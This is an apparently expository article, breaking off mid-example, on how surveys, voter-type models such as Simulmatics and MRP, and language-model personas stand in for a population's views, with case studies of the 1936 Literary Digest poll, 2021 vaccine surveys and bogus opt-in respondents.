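# Speaking for a population through proxies: surveys, simulated respondents and AI representatives

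## Why a population's views are gathered through proxies

Governments, companies and researchers often want to know what a large population thinks about a question but cannot ask everyone, so they rely on proxies. A proxy is a person, sample or model whose answers an institution treats as the answers of people it did not ask. The thousand respondents to an opinion poll are a survey-based proxy for a much larger group. A model-based proxy is a statistical or language model that predicts what people would answer, sometimes without new interviews. Sample polls became a regular part of politics in the 1930s, and by 1960 an American company was using a computer model of voter types to predict voters' reactions. In the 2020s, researchers began to prompt language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer as citizens, and later to argue on behalf of real ones.

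### Too many people and too many questions

One reason to use proxies is that hearing everyone directly takes too long. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) calculated how long an assembly would last if each member spoke for ten minutes. Twenty people would need a little over three hours, and a village with a hundred adults would need two eight-hour days. Ten thousand citizens would need 208 such days, or 625 if each spoke for half an hour. Electing a representative does not solve the problem. A member of the US House of Representatives with 400,000 adults in the district would need more than twenty years to give each of them ten minutes, even working eight hours every day of the year.

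Dahl called it absurd to assume that everyone would want to speak. At most meetings a few people do the talking and become, in effect, representatives of the rest, though nothing ensures that they resemble the people they represent. He cites a study of the records of 1,129 Vermont town meetings held between 1970 and 1994, which found that on average 19 percent of a town's eligible voters attended and 7 percent spoke. Even in about the most open kind of government there is, those who spoke became proxies for the town, although nobody had picked them as a sample of it.

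Ten thousand people can vote on the same day, but a vote carries little information. Parties bundle many proposals together, which spares citizens the work of judging each one, but Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that there is no guarantee that the bundles on offer suit every voter. If citizens choose between individual proposals instead, they have to do that work themselves. One experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election took 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates and had volunteers choose between random pairs. Those two programmes alone gave 2,211 possible pairs, far more than a volunteer could be expected to judge. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that legislatures pass thousands of laws, while citizens have limited time to research any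 of them.

Existing forms of consultation capture only a small part of a population's views. A poll usually asks for a few judgments, and its results can shift with the wording, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* In a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, studies and discusses a question in depth before giving a judgment. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe such forums as expensive, slow to convene and limited to a small part of the population at a time.

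Pollsters also face the problem that many people have no opinion to collect. Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice in a row, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. Converse proposed that the public consists of a hard core with a fixed view and a remainder who answer at random. If a share *s* of the public belongs to the hard core, the share who repeat their answer to a two-sided question is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, and thirteen in twenty puts *s* at only three in ten. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private enterprise in fields like housing and electrical power. It fitted other issues somewhat less well, which Converse attributed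 to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

Converse answered the objection that the questions were badly written by picking out people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the same standard questions were substantially steadier, so the wording worked well enough for those who cared about the subject.

Some people will even give an opinion on a law that does not exist. The polling firm YouGov asked Britons whether the government should repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act 1975. Jonathan Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports that 18 percent took a side, split evenly. Among Labour voters, 12 percent were for repeal and 11 percent against. When YouGov told another group that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10 percent of Labour voters were for it and 24 percent against. These subsamples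 were small, and most respondents declined to answer. Still, the result complicates the idea of an accurate proxy, because a proxy that matched this public would have to decline as often as real people do and change its answers with party labels as they did.

### Building the proxy and getting its answers

Using a proxy involves building it, getting answers from it, and combining the answers into a result. A pollster draws a sample, interviews the people in it, and computes percentages. A researcher using a language model writes descriptions of people, gives the model the question with each description, and tallies the answers. Any of these steps can fail even when the others go well. For example, a poll can mislead if its sample is unrepresentative or its question is loaded, even when people answer honestly.

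For the first step, random sampling is the benchmark for other methods. The pollster picks respondents at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and nobody can volunteer. Sampling met resistance at first. In 1895, Anders Kiær, the founder of Statistics Norway, proposed replacing a national census with a representative sample, and a world congress of statisticians rejected the idea almost unanimously, according to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in Scientific American's *The Secret Sauce in Opinion Polling*.

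The mathematics is on Kiær's side. If a simple random sample of *n* people gives a share *p* for some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,067, this comes to 3 percentage points, the example in Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. A pollster who repeated the survey a hundred times would expect about 95 of the results to fall within 3 points of the true figure. The formula does not include the size of the population. A correction factor shrinks the margin when the sample is a sizeable part of the population, but the factor is already about 0.975 when the population is twenty times the sample. Macmillan's textbook page *Sampling from large populations* gives that ratio as the point past which population size has essentially no effect. A common comparison is with tasting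 soup, where a cook who has stirred well learns as much from one spoonful whether the pot is large or small. The margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many interviews.

Because of that square root, small groups have much larger margins of error. A group that makes up 15 percent of the population supplies about 160 of the 1,067 respondents, and its margin is 8 points. Larger surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) lists a margin of 1.8 points for all 5,511 adults, but 5.5 points for the 554 Black adults and 8.5 for the 230 Asian adults. So a proxy can have a small topline error (the gap between its answer and the whole population's) and a large subgroup error (the same gap within one group). Cheap simulated respondents look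 most attractive for these small groups, but they are probably also hardest to check there, because there are few real answers to compare them with.

The formula depends on the people selected by chance answering, and mostly they no longer do. Pew's telephone response rate fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2019, according to The Week's *How to read polls like a pro*. Those who answer also differ from those who don't; college graduates, for instance, are more willing to take surveys. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose graduates are 40 percent of a population but 60 percent of a sample, and that 60 percent of graduates favour a policy against 40 percent of everyone else. The raw result is 52 percent in favour. The pollster then counts each graduate as 40/60, or two thirds of a person,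 and each non-graduate as 60/40, or one and a half, and the result drops to 48 percent, which is no longer a majority. Real surveys balance many traits at once, and Pew typically uses twelve, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024).

Weighting makes estimates less precise. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 points for 5,511 respondents, but Pew reports 1.8, the margin for a simple random sample of about 3,000. A larger problem is that weighting assumes, in the example above, that the non-graduates who answered hold the same views as those who hung up. If they don't, no weight on education will correct the result. The choice of weights matters too. Josh Clinton (2024), writing for the site *Good Authority*, showed that simple, defensible decisions by pollsters could move Kamala Harris's reported lead over Donald Trump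 from 0.9 points to 9.

The record of election polls suggests how often proxies go wrong. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23 percent missed by more than their theoretical margin, whereas sampling error alone would produce 5 percent. More respondents would not have helped much because of shared error, a mistake that many proxies make in the same direction, so that averaging does not remove it. Meng estimated that in 2016 the correlation between supporting Trump and giving a pollster an honest answer was only about half a percent. With that much self-selection, 2.3 million responses have the same expected error as 400 from a random sample.

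A language model supplies the answers as well as the respondents. It has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to follow the words it is given. A researcher gives it a persona, a description such as "a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio who attends church", followed by a survey question. The model produces an answer that its training makes likely after such a description, without anyone asking a real nurse. Personas can be based on real statistics. Anthis and colleagues drew traits such as age, gender and occupation from distributions that match the US population, then had a language model write a life story for each combination. They used these personas to develop their system and did not intend them as accurate forecasts of what people would do. A set of answers from many personas is called a synthetic sample. A researcher can apply the margin-of-error formula to it,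 but the result describes only the variation among the model's answers and puts no bound on how far they are from the public's.

### Combining the answers

The last step needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual answers or rankings into one collective result. Counting the answers is usually enough for a yes-or-no question, but with three options there may be no majority choice.

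Say a town can afford a library, a park or a clinic, and three voters rank them:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | library | park | clinic |
| Ben | park | clinic | library |
| Cora | clinic | library | park |

Ana and Cora prefer the library to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to the clinic, and Ben and Cora prefer the clinic to the library. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the order decides the outcome. The clinic wins if the first vote is between the library and the park, but the library wins if the first vote is between the park and the clinic. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three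 conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks each pair of options solely by how individuals rank that pair, and no one person's ranking always prevails.

More accurate proxies would not solve this problem. A model that reproduced the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cora perfectly would also reproduce the circle, and whoever chose the aggregation rule would still be choosing which of the three buildings wins.

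### What it takes to represent someone

Even if the proxy is accurate and the rule is reasonable, it is still unclear in what sense the proxy represents anyone. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes four kinds of representation; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets them out. Formal representation concerns a representative's position and has two parts. Authorisation is the process by which someone gains the standing to act for others, and accountability is the power of those others to punish the representative or get a response. Neither part sets a standard for how well the representative does the job, so a lazy legislator who won a fair election and must face another still qualifies. Descriptive representation depends on how closely the representative resembles the represented. Substantive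 representation means acting in other people's interests, and the test is whether the results serve them. Symbolic representation depends on whether the represented accept someone as standing for them.

Someone can represent people in one sense but not in another. A lawyer may have nothing in common with a client and still serve the client well. The respondents to a random poll resemble the public by design, yet the public never authorised them and cannot dismiss them. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* recalls that Edmund Burke and James Madison valued representation partly because a deliberating body could refine public preferences rather than just reproduce them. Converse's findings give that view some support, since accurately reproducing answers that people gave almost at random provides little guidance for policy. But representatives who refine people's preferences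 can also replace them with their own, so they need to be accountable. A synthetic sample can at best resemble the population, and whether resemblance could ever be enough is disputed.

How closely a proxy matches the people it represents has to be measured at more than one level. If fifty people support a proposal and fifty oppose it, a model that gets every person's view backwards still predicts the total correctly. A model can also get the total right by overstating support among young people by ten points and understating it by the same amount among an equal number of older people. A model that predicts ninety people in a hundred correctly may still miss the total by ten points if all its errors are in the same direction. How much each kind of error matters depends on the use. A ministry that wants to know whether a tax is popular can tolerate mistakes about individuals, but a person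 whose AI agent votes for them needs it to get their own view right.

Low and colleagues divide any deliberative system into representation, aggregation and revision, the last being how the collective result changes as people's views change. They observe that people whom a model simulates usually have no way to see, sanction or correct what it does, even where the results may affect their lives. A poll respondent at least knows what they answered. Any proxy should be checked for accuracy about the population as a whole, the groups within it, and individuals. It also matters whether the people it stands for can find out what it answered in their name and change it.

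## The Literary Digest poll of 1936 and the vaccine surveys of 2021

A poll of real people can badly misrepresent the public even when millions answer. The best-known case is the poll that *The Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, ran before the 1936 presidential election between the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt, and the Republican Alf Landon. The magazine had correctly predicted the winner of the previous five elections. Its polls were also good for business, because readers liked them and every ballot came with a subscription form, according to the website History Matters.

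### Ten million postcards

The *Digest* mailed postcard ballots to about 10 million people. Most of the names came from telephone directories and car registrations, and others from sources such as club rosters, voter rolls and city directories. Nearly 2.4 million people returned their ballots, as Lusinchi (2012) recounts in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*. Landon received 54 percent of the returned ballots and Roosevelt 41 percent, but Roosevelt won the election with 61 percent of the vote. With minor candidates excluded, the poll underestimated Roosevelt's share by 19.6 points, at 42.9 percent instead of 62.5. A random sample of the same size would have had a margin of error of about 0.06 points.

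The magazine had printed its figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted", and it went out of business two years later. George Gallup, who had founded a rival polling organisation in 1935, predicted both that Roosevelt would win and that the *Digest* would get it wrong. Using a sample of only 3,000 people, he predicted that the magazine would put Roosevelt at 44 percent, one point from the figure it published, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*. Collecting some 2.4 million cards therefore gave the magazine almost the same result as 3,000 would have.

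### Why the *Digest* was wrong

The usual explanation is that the magazine's mailing lists reached the wrong people, because during the Depression telephones and cars belonged mostly to better-off people, who leaned Republican. Gallup and his fellow pollsters promoted this account, which helped them sell their own methods, and textbooks have repeated it. But the magazine's editors had some evidence against it. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown they had mailed ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, whether or not they had telephones, and the returned ballots favoured Landon there too. The editors wondered why only one in five of the Chicago voters had replied, and why so many of those were Republicans, but they didn't connect the two facts.

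In 1932 the Digest's editors had already told readers that too few Democrats in Rhode Island and Massachusetts had returned their ballots, and they correctly expected Roosevelt to carry both states despite the poll's figures. In 1936 they again thought the poll overstated the Republican share in those states, but they decided to trust it on who would win.

The best data on the dispute come from a Gallup poll of May 1937. Don Cahalan, a master's student at the University of Iowa, persuaded Gallup's organisation to ask people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988 and found that owners of cars and telephones had backed Roosevelt, though less strongly than other people. He also found that the *Digest* would have predicted the right winner if everyone who received a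 ballot had returned it. He still judged the lists to be the larger problem, attributing 11 points of the error to them and 7 to nonresponse (people not replying).

Lusinchi reverses that ranking. In the Gallup sample, 64 percent of those who had received a ballot said they had returned it, but the true figure was 24 percent. Because people who replied leaned towards Landon, this excess made the whole mailing list look more Republican than it was. Lusinchi reweighted the sample to match the true response rate and the *Digest*'s actual result. He estimates that Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was 42.9 percent among those who replied, 60.9 percent among those who didn't, and 56.6 percent on the list as a whole. The lists account for 5.9 points of the error (62.5 minus 56.6) and nonresponse for 13.7 (56.6 minus 42.9). About 31 percent of Landon's supporters on the list returned the ballot,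 against 18 percent of Roosevelt's.

The exact split is less certain than these decimals suggest. Lusinchi corrected the figures for people who replied using the votes the *Digest* had published, but he had no such record for people who didn't reply, so he applied the same correction to them. If he had left their figures uncorrected, Roosevelt's share among them would be 66.1 percent, and the lists would account for only about 2 points. For Squire's 11 points to be right, that share would have to be about 54 percent. The Gallup poll also relied on people's memories six months after the election. Still, in both analyses a majority of the mailing list supported Roosevelt, so the lists alone can't explain why the magazine picked the wrong man.

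A separate survey in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, supports the same conclusion. Cahalan telephoned a random sample of people from the *Digest*'s telephone list there. They had split 53 to 47 for Landon, close to the city's even vote, but Landon's supporters were twice as likely to have returned their *Digest* ballots.

A higher response rate would not necessarily have made the poll accurate. The *Digest* got 15 percent of its ballots back in 1932, when it was right, and 24 percent in 1936, when it was wrong. Lusinchi suggests that opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to protest. The cards also asked how people had voted in 1932, and only 48 percent of those who replied recalled voting for Roosevelt, who had won 57 percent. That gap could have warned the *Digest* that its sample was skewed. Weighting the cards by the 1932 vote would have shown Roosevelt winning again, though still with a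 large error.

### Three surveys of the same vaccination campaign

Pollsters can seldom check their results against the truth except after elections. In 2021 they could also check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys of American adults. The largest was the Delphi-Facebook survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook. The other two were the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse and a much smaller survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for the news site Axios.

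| Survey | How it reached people | Typical size | Share of those invited who took part | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | invitation in the Facebook feed | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | text message and email | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | standing panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points |

Both big surveys greatly overestimated how many people were vaccinated. Their margins of error were tiny and almost never included the CDC's figure, while the Ipsos survey's margins included it in ten of eleven waves.

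Weighting caused part of the error. The Facebook survey weighted its respondents by traits such as age, gender and state, but not by education or race. People with no more than a high-school education make up 39 percent of American adults but were only 21 percent of its weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had a dose. Yet the Household Pulse did weight by education and race and was still off by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Ipsos wave using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. How Ipsos recruited its respondents evidently mattered more than how it weighted them. It drew home addresses at random, wrote to people by post, and gave a tablet and internet access to those who had none.

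Surveys elsewhere were also inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India the international version of the Facebook survey was wrong by 37 points on average, compared with 14 for a designed survey about a tenth of its size. Smaller surveys were not always accurate either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official counts for adults under 60, and 29 missed by more than chance would explain. Of those 29, 24 were too high, so averaging them would have left much of the error in place.

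### Meng's identity

Bradley and colleagues analysed these errors with a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. To derive it, give each person in the population two numbers. *G* is the person's true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. *R* is 1 if the survey records an answer from that person and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of *R* over the whole population is *f*, the share who answered. The survey's result is the average of *G* among people with *R* = 1, which is the same as the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* gives the error:

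error = (average of *RG* − *f* × average of *G*) / *f*.

The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which measures how far answering the survey and saying yes go together. A covariance always equals the correlation of the two quantities times both of their standard deviations. Since *R* is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing that by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*). The result is

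error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between answering and opinion, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when the public is evenly divided and smaller when it leans one way. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the pollster obtained the sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

Suppose that one adult in a thousand answers a survey, about the share that the Facebook survey reached each week. Suppose also that the public is evenly divided and that *ρ*, the correlation between supporting a proposal and answering the survey, is 0.01, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation. The square root of 0.999/0.001 is 31.6, so the error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.158, or about 16 points. The survey would report 66 percent support when the true figure is 50 percent. Response rates of about 13 in 10,000 among supporters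 and 7 in 10,000 among opponents are enough to produce this correlation.

The same error can be expressed as a sample size. A simple random sample of *n* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for *n* gives the effective sample size,

*n*(eff) = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²),

for a large population. In the example this is 0.001/0.999 × 10,000, or about ten. In a country of 250 million adults, the survey would have 250,000 respondents and be as accurate as a random sample of ten people. Bradley and colleagues calculated an effective size below ten for the Facebook survey in April 2021. For the *Digest*, the published votes imply a correlation of about −0.09 between supporting Roosevelt and returning a card, which makes its 2.3 million cards for the two main candidates worth about six randomly chosen voters.

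Collecting more answers in the same way would not help. If a reminder doubled everyone's chance of replying, 26 in 10,000 supporters and 14 in 10,000 opponents would answer. The survey's estimate would still be 66 percent, but with a smaller margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

The formula also shows why population size doesn't matter in a random sample. When chance alone decides who answers, *ρ* is typically about 1/√*N* in a population of *N* people, or about 0.00006 for 250 million adults. For a small sample, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is roughly √(*N*/*n*), so multiplying it by *ρ* and *σ* cancels *N* and leaves the usual standard error, *σ*/√*n*. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, *ρ* depends on their habits and feelings and need not be that small, so population size matters again.

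A pollster can't work out *ρ* from the survey alone, because it includes only people who answered. The calculation also requires an outside figure, such as an election result or a count of vaccine doses, and no such figure exists for most questions of opinion.

### What the Facebook survey was for

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination, but dispute the claim that this made it nearly worthless. They explain that they built it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in particular cities and counties, which takes tens of thousands of answers a day. A bias that stays about the same doesn't hide such a rise.

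They also tested how well the survey could rank the states by vaccination rate, as a government might want to do before sending help to the slowest. In late March 2021 its ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's. But the states' rates were still close together then, and the two researchers calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May the rates had spread out and the two rankings agreed closely. A random sample of ten people could not rank fifty states, so an effective sample size for one task is a poor guide to others.

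Bradley and colleagues replied that the survey got changes wrong too, because its error grew as the campaign went on. Reinhart and Tibshirani show how this can happen with a simple model. Half the population is keen on vaccination, and the other half is half as likely to get a dose and a quarter as likely to answer a survey. When 20 percent of the keen half have had a dose, the true national rate is 15 percent and the survey reports 18. When 80 percent of them have, the true rate is 60 percent and the survey reports 72. The error has grown from 3 points to 12, although nobody has become more or less willing to answer. The survey correctly shows vaccination rising but exaggerates the rise by a fifth. The real survey also seems to have been useful for spotting where and when things changed, but a poor guide to how many people had had a dose. The Delphi Group had nevertheless published national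 vaccination estimates from it.

Question wording may account for some of the gap. The two big surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say yes about a relative. Nobody tested the two wordings on the same population, so some of the gap that seems to come from who answered could come from people's reluctance to admit they were unvaccinated.

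### What random selection repaired

Gallup beat the *Digest* without using random sampling. His interviewers had to fill quotas for traits such as age and gender, but they largely chose whom to approach and tended to avoid the poorest people. He predicted the right winner but underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 6.8 points. Lusinchi estimates that the *Digest* would have done about as well as Gallup if everyone on its list had replied.

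With random selection, neither interviewers nor volunteers decide who is asked. People can still refuse, but refusals at that stage distort the result less. If some people in a random sample don't answer, Meng's formula applies to the sample drawn, with *f* as the response rate. The table shows the result for an evenly divided public when the correlation between answering and opinion is 0.01 in every case.

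| Share who answer | Supporters who answer | Opponents who answer | Error | As accurate as a random sample of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.5 points | 10,000 |
| 6% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 2 points | 640 |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 16 points | 10 |

The middle row has the response rate that Pew's telephone polls had reached by 2019. At that rate, a small difference in willingness to answer produces a two-point error, enough for a poll to pick the wrong winner in a close election. More calls would not remove the error, and weighting might not either. Pollsters have since tried to correct such samples by modelling types of voter. Researchers who replace respondents with simulated people face the same difficulty when the simulated people share an error.

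### People who answer without meaning it

Meng's formula assumes that the recorded answers are true, but in many cheap online polls a good number are false. These opt-in polls recruit through advertisements and email lists and let anyone sign up, usually for a small reward. Some participants, whom pollsters call bogus respondents, make no effort to answer truthfully because they just want to finish quickly and collect the reward. If 7 percent of a sample say yes to everything, a trait that 1 percent of people have will seem to belong to about 8 percent.

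AI makes this kind of fraud easier to commit on a large scale. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who led the centre's work on methods, calculated that someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar apiece, could make $30,000 a month. Pew selects its own panel members at random from home addresses and allows each one account. Members take fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. Kennedy added that opt-in polls can match polls of random samples on simple questions about all adults, such as approval of the president, but produce false results for young adults and for rare behaviour.

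In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested how well pollsters can remove such respondents. Just after the 2024 presidential election, Pew asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9 percent said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen percent claimed at least one of the four.

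Removing that 18 percent cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions, a common sign of bogus answering, from 7 percent to 1 percent. A commercial screening service did almost as well but rejected nearly half the sample. Matching people to a national file of registered voters raised the share of yes-sayers to 12 percent. This method discards anyone who won't give a name and address, and those people were more honest on average than the ones who would.

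All three methods also made the poll less accurate about the election. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48 percent, which was right for Harris and 2 points low for Trump. Screening produced a Harris lead of 3 to 7 points. The unscreened poll had come close to the true result because two errors happened to cancel out. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, and the bogus ones disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents simply name whoever won, since in an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election such respondents mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden.

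## Electorates built from voter types: Simulmatics in 1960 and the Xbox poll of 2012

When respondents don't resemble the public, a pollster can divide the public into types of voter, estimate what each type thinks, and combine the estimates according to each type's share of the public. Statisticians did this in 2012 to correct a survey of video gamers. In 1960, an American company called the Simulmatics Corporation had used old polls to predict how each type of voter would react to an issue in a campaign that had barely begun.

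### The 480 voter types

Ed Greenfield, an advertising man whose consulting firm had worked on Adlai Stevenson's losing presidential campaign in 1956, founded Simulmatics in 1959. According to Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from an article by the historian Jill Lepore, he thought the Democrats needed a secret weapon against Richard Nixon. Greenfield and Ithiel de Sola Pool, the political scientist who led the research, explained the idea using the example of a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. Their model might show that the speech would lose the Democrats 2 to 3 percent of the vote in southern states they would carry anyway, but gain them half a percent in a crucial northern state.

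The data came from fifty surveys taken between 1952 and 1958, comprising more than 85,000 interviews stored on punch cards at the Roper Public Opinion Research Center. *Methodological Innovation and Substantive Progress in Empirical Research* (Janda, 1963) describes how Pool's team sorted the respondents into 480 types, such as eastern, metropolitan, lower-income, white, Protestant, male Democrats. Pooling the surveys gave an average of about 177 interviews per type, compared with three or four from a single survey. The team then tabulated how each type had answered questions on 52 groups of issues.

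To get a figure for a state, the team needed to know how many people of each type lived there. The example type specifies a region but not a state, so a voter of that type in Maine would count the same as one in New York.

Religion was the question that mattered most to the Kennedy campaign. John F. Kennedy was a Catholic, many Protestants were reluctant to vote for one, and his advisers had to decide whether he should play the subject down or confront it. Protestant Democrats had a partisan reason to support Kennedy and a religious reason not to, and for Catholic Republicans it was the reverse. Political scientists called such voters cross-pressured.

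The computer made a separate calculation for each of the 480 types, with equations suited to the type. It used four figures: the type's turnout record, its voting intentions in 1956 and in 1958, and how much anti-Catholic feeling its members had expressed. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 70 percent of a type of Protestant Democrats had backed the Democrats in 1958, and that 20 percent of those supporters had given anti-Catholic answers. If all of those who gave anti-Catholic answers deserted Kennedy over religion, he would keep 56 percent of the type. The method didn't require interviewing these voters about Kennedy, but it did require an assumption about how many people with anti-Catholic views would act on them.

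The starting point mattered too. *Election Simulation* (1965), a scholarly article about the project, notes that the equation for Protestant Republicans started from the 1956 vote. Dwight Eisenhower had won that election in a landslide, so starting there biased the equation towards Nixon.

Simulmatics concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the Protestant votes he would lose in an openly bitter fight over religion, but had not yet gained the votes such a fight could bring him. According to Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), the company calculated that addressing the issue directly would lose him eleven states with 122 electoral votes and win him six with 132. A mistake about one medium-sized state could have wiped out that net gain of ten electoral votes.

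### How accurate it was, and whether Kennedy used it

After the election, Pool and his colleague Robert Abelson compared their simulated campaign with the real result. The correlation between predicted and actual votes across the states was 0.82, so the simulation accounted for about two thirds of the variation between states. A prediction based on state election returns had a correlation of only 0.44. The result is more impressive because the simulation used no political data from after October 1958, two years before the vote.

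But a correlation measures only whether a prediction puts the states in roughly the right order, with roughly the right spacing. If the simulation had overstated Kennedy's vote by ten points in every state, the correlation would still have been 0.82, but a campaign using it to count electoral votes would have badly miscounted. The comparison also tests the advice only indirectly, because the simulation described a campaign dominated by religion and nobody could observe what would have happened if Kennedy had kept quiet about religion.

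It is unclear whether the advice changed anything. Less than three weeks after Robert Kennedy received the report, his brother spoke about his faith to a gathering of ministers in Houston, as the report had recommended. The campaign's spokesman, Pierre Salinger, later said "We did not use the machine", which the book *The Victory Lab* calls a lie. Even if the candidate's advisers read the report, they may have been planning to confront the issue anyway. In 1962 the political philosopher Leo Strauss wondered more broadly whether the new quantitative political science had found anything important that intelligent politicians and journalists did not already know. Janda offered the Simulmatics project as an answer to such critics. Its results on the differences between states are a fairly good answer, but its advice to Kennedy is a weaker one, since an experienced politician could have reached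 the same view without a computer.

Others took the machine seriously. The Yale political scientist Harold Lasswell called it "the A-bomb of the social sciences". In Eugene Burdick's 1964 novel about it, *The 480*, a group of Republicans hires a company called Simulation Enterprises to help an engineer with no political experience win the presidency. One character explains that a pollster reaches only a small part of a person's mind, while the company can predict how people will react to something they have never heard of, such as a vote on leaving the United Nations. An older politician is uneasy that "unreal people were being asked invented questions", even though he has just heard that real voters will behave as the computer predicts.

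The feature Burdick picked out made the method attractive, but it is also where the method is hardest to check. Researchers can compare a simulation with old answers if pollsters have already asked about the subject, but for a new subject they have only the modeller's theory of how old attitudes will turn into new votes. The same difficulty returned when researchers began asking language models to answer as personas. Researchers had to change the 1960 model's equations even to reuse it for the 1964 contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. Janda, in *Computer applications in political science*, counted this as a benefit because it forced them to spell out vague ideas about what moves voters.

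Simulmatics sold advice to advertisers such as Colgate-Palmolive, but by the mid-1960s it was struggling because it lacked enough data for most of its projects, according to Data & Society. Australian Book Review called its election work for *The New York Times* in 1962 and 1964 "a bit of a disaster". The company then surveyed people in Vietnam about the effects of American psychological warfare, and the Department of Defense became a client. It also tried to predict riots in American cities, and by August 1970 it was bankrupt.

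Lepore's *If Then*, a history of Simulmatics, presents the company's scientists as forerunners of Facebook and of Cambridge Analytica, which sold voter profiling to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. That seems right about their ambition, but the company's record gives little reason to think it could manipulate an electorate. Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook* similarly objects that Simulmatics mostly tried to do what Lepore credits it with doing.

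### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Statisticians later developed a more disciplined way to use voter types, called multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). It uses people's answers to the question at hand, so it doesn't need a theory of how they would react to the question. The pollster first divides the population into cells, such as women over 65 with a college degree in Ohio. A statistical model then estimates opinion in each cell, using answers from similar cells when a cell has few respondents. Finally, the pollster weights each cell's estimate by the number of people in the population who belong to that cell, usually taken from census data.

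The last step is called poststratification. If cell *j* contains *N*ⱼ people and the estimated support in it is *y*ⱼ, the estimate for the whole population is

*y* = Σ *N*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ.

To get an estimate for one state, or for women, the pollster adds up only the cells that belong to it.

Suppose a region has 100,000 adults, and 1,000 of them, mostly young men, answer an online poll about a new tax.

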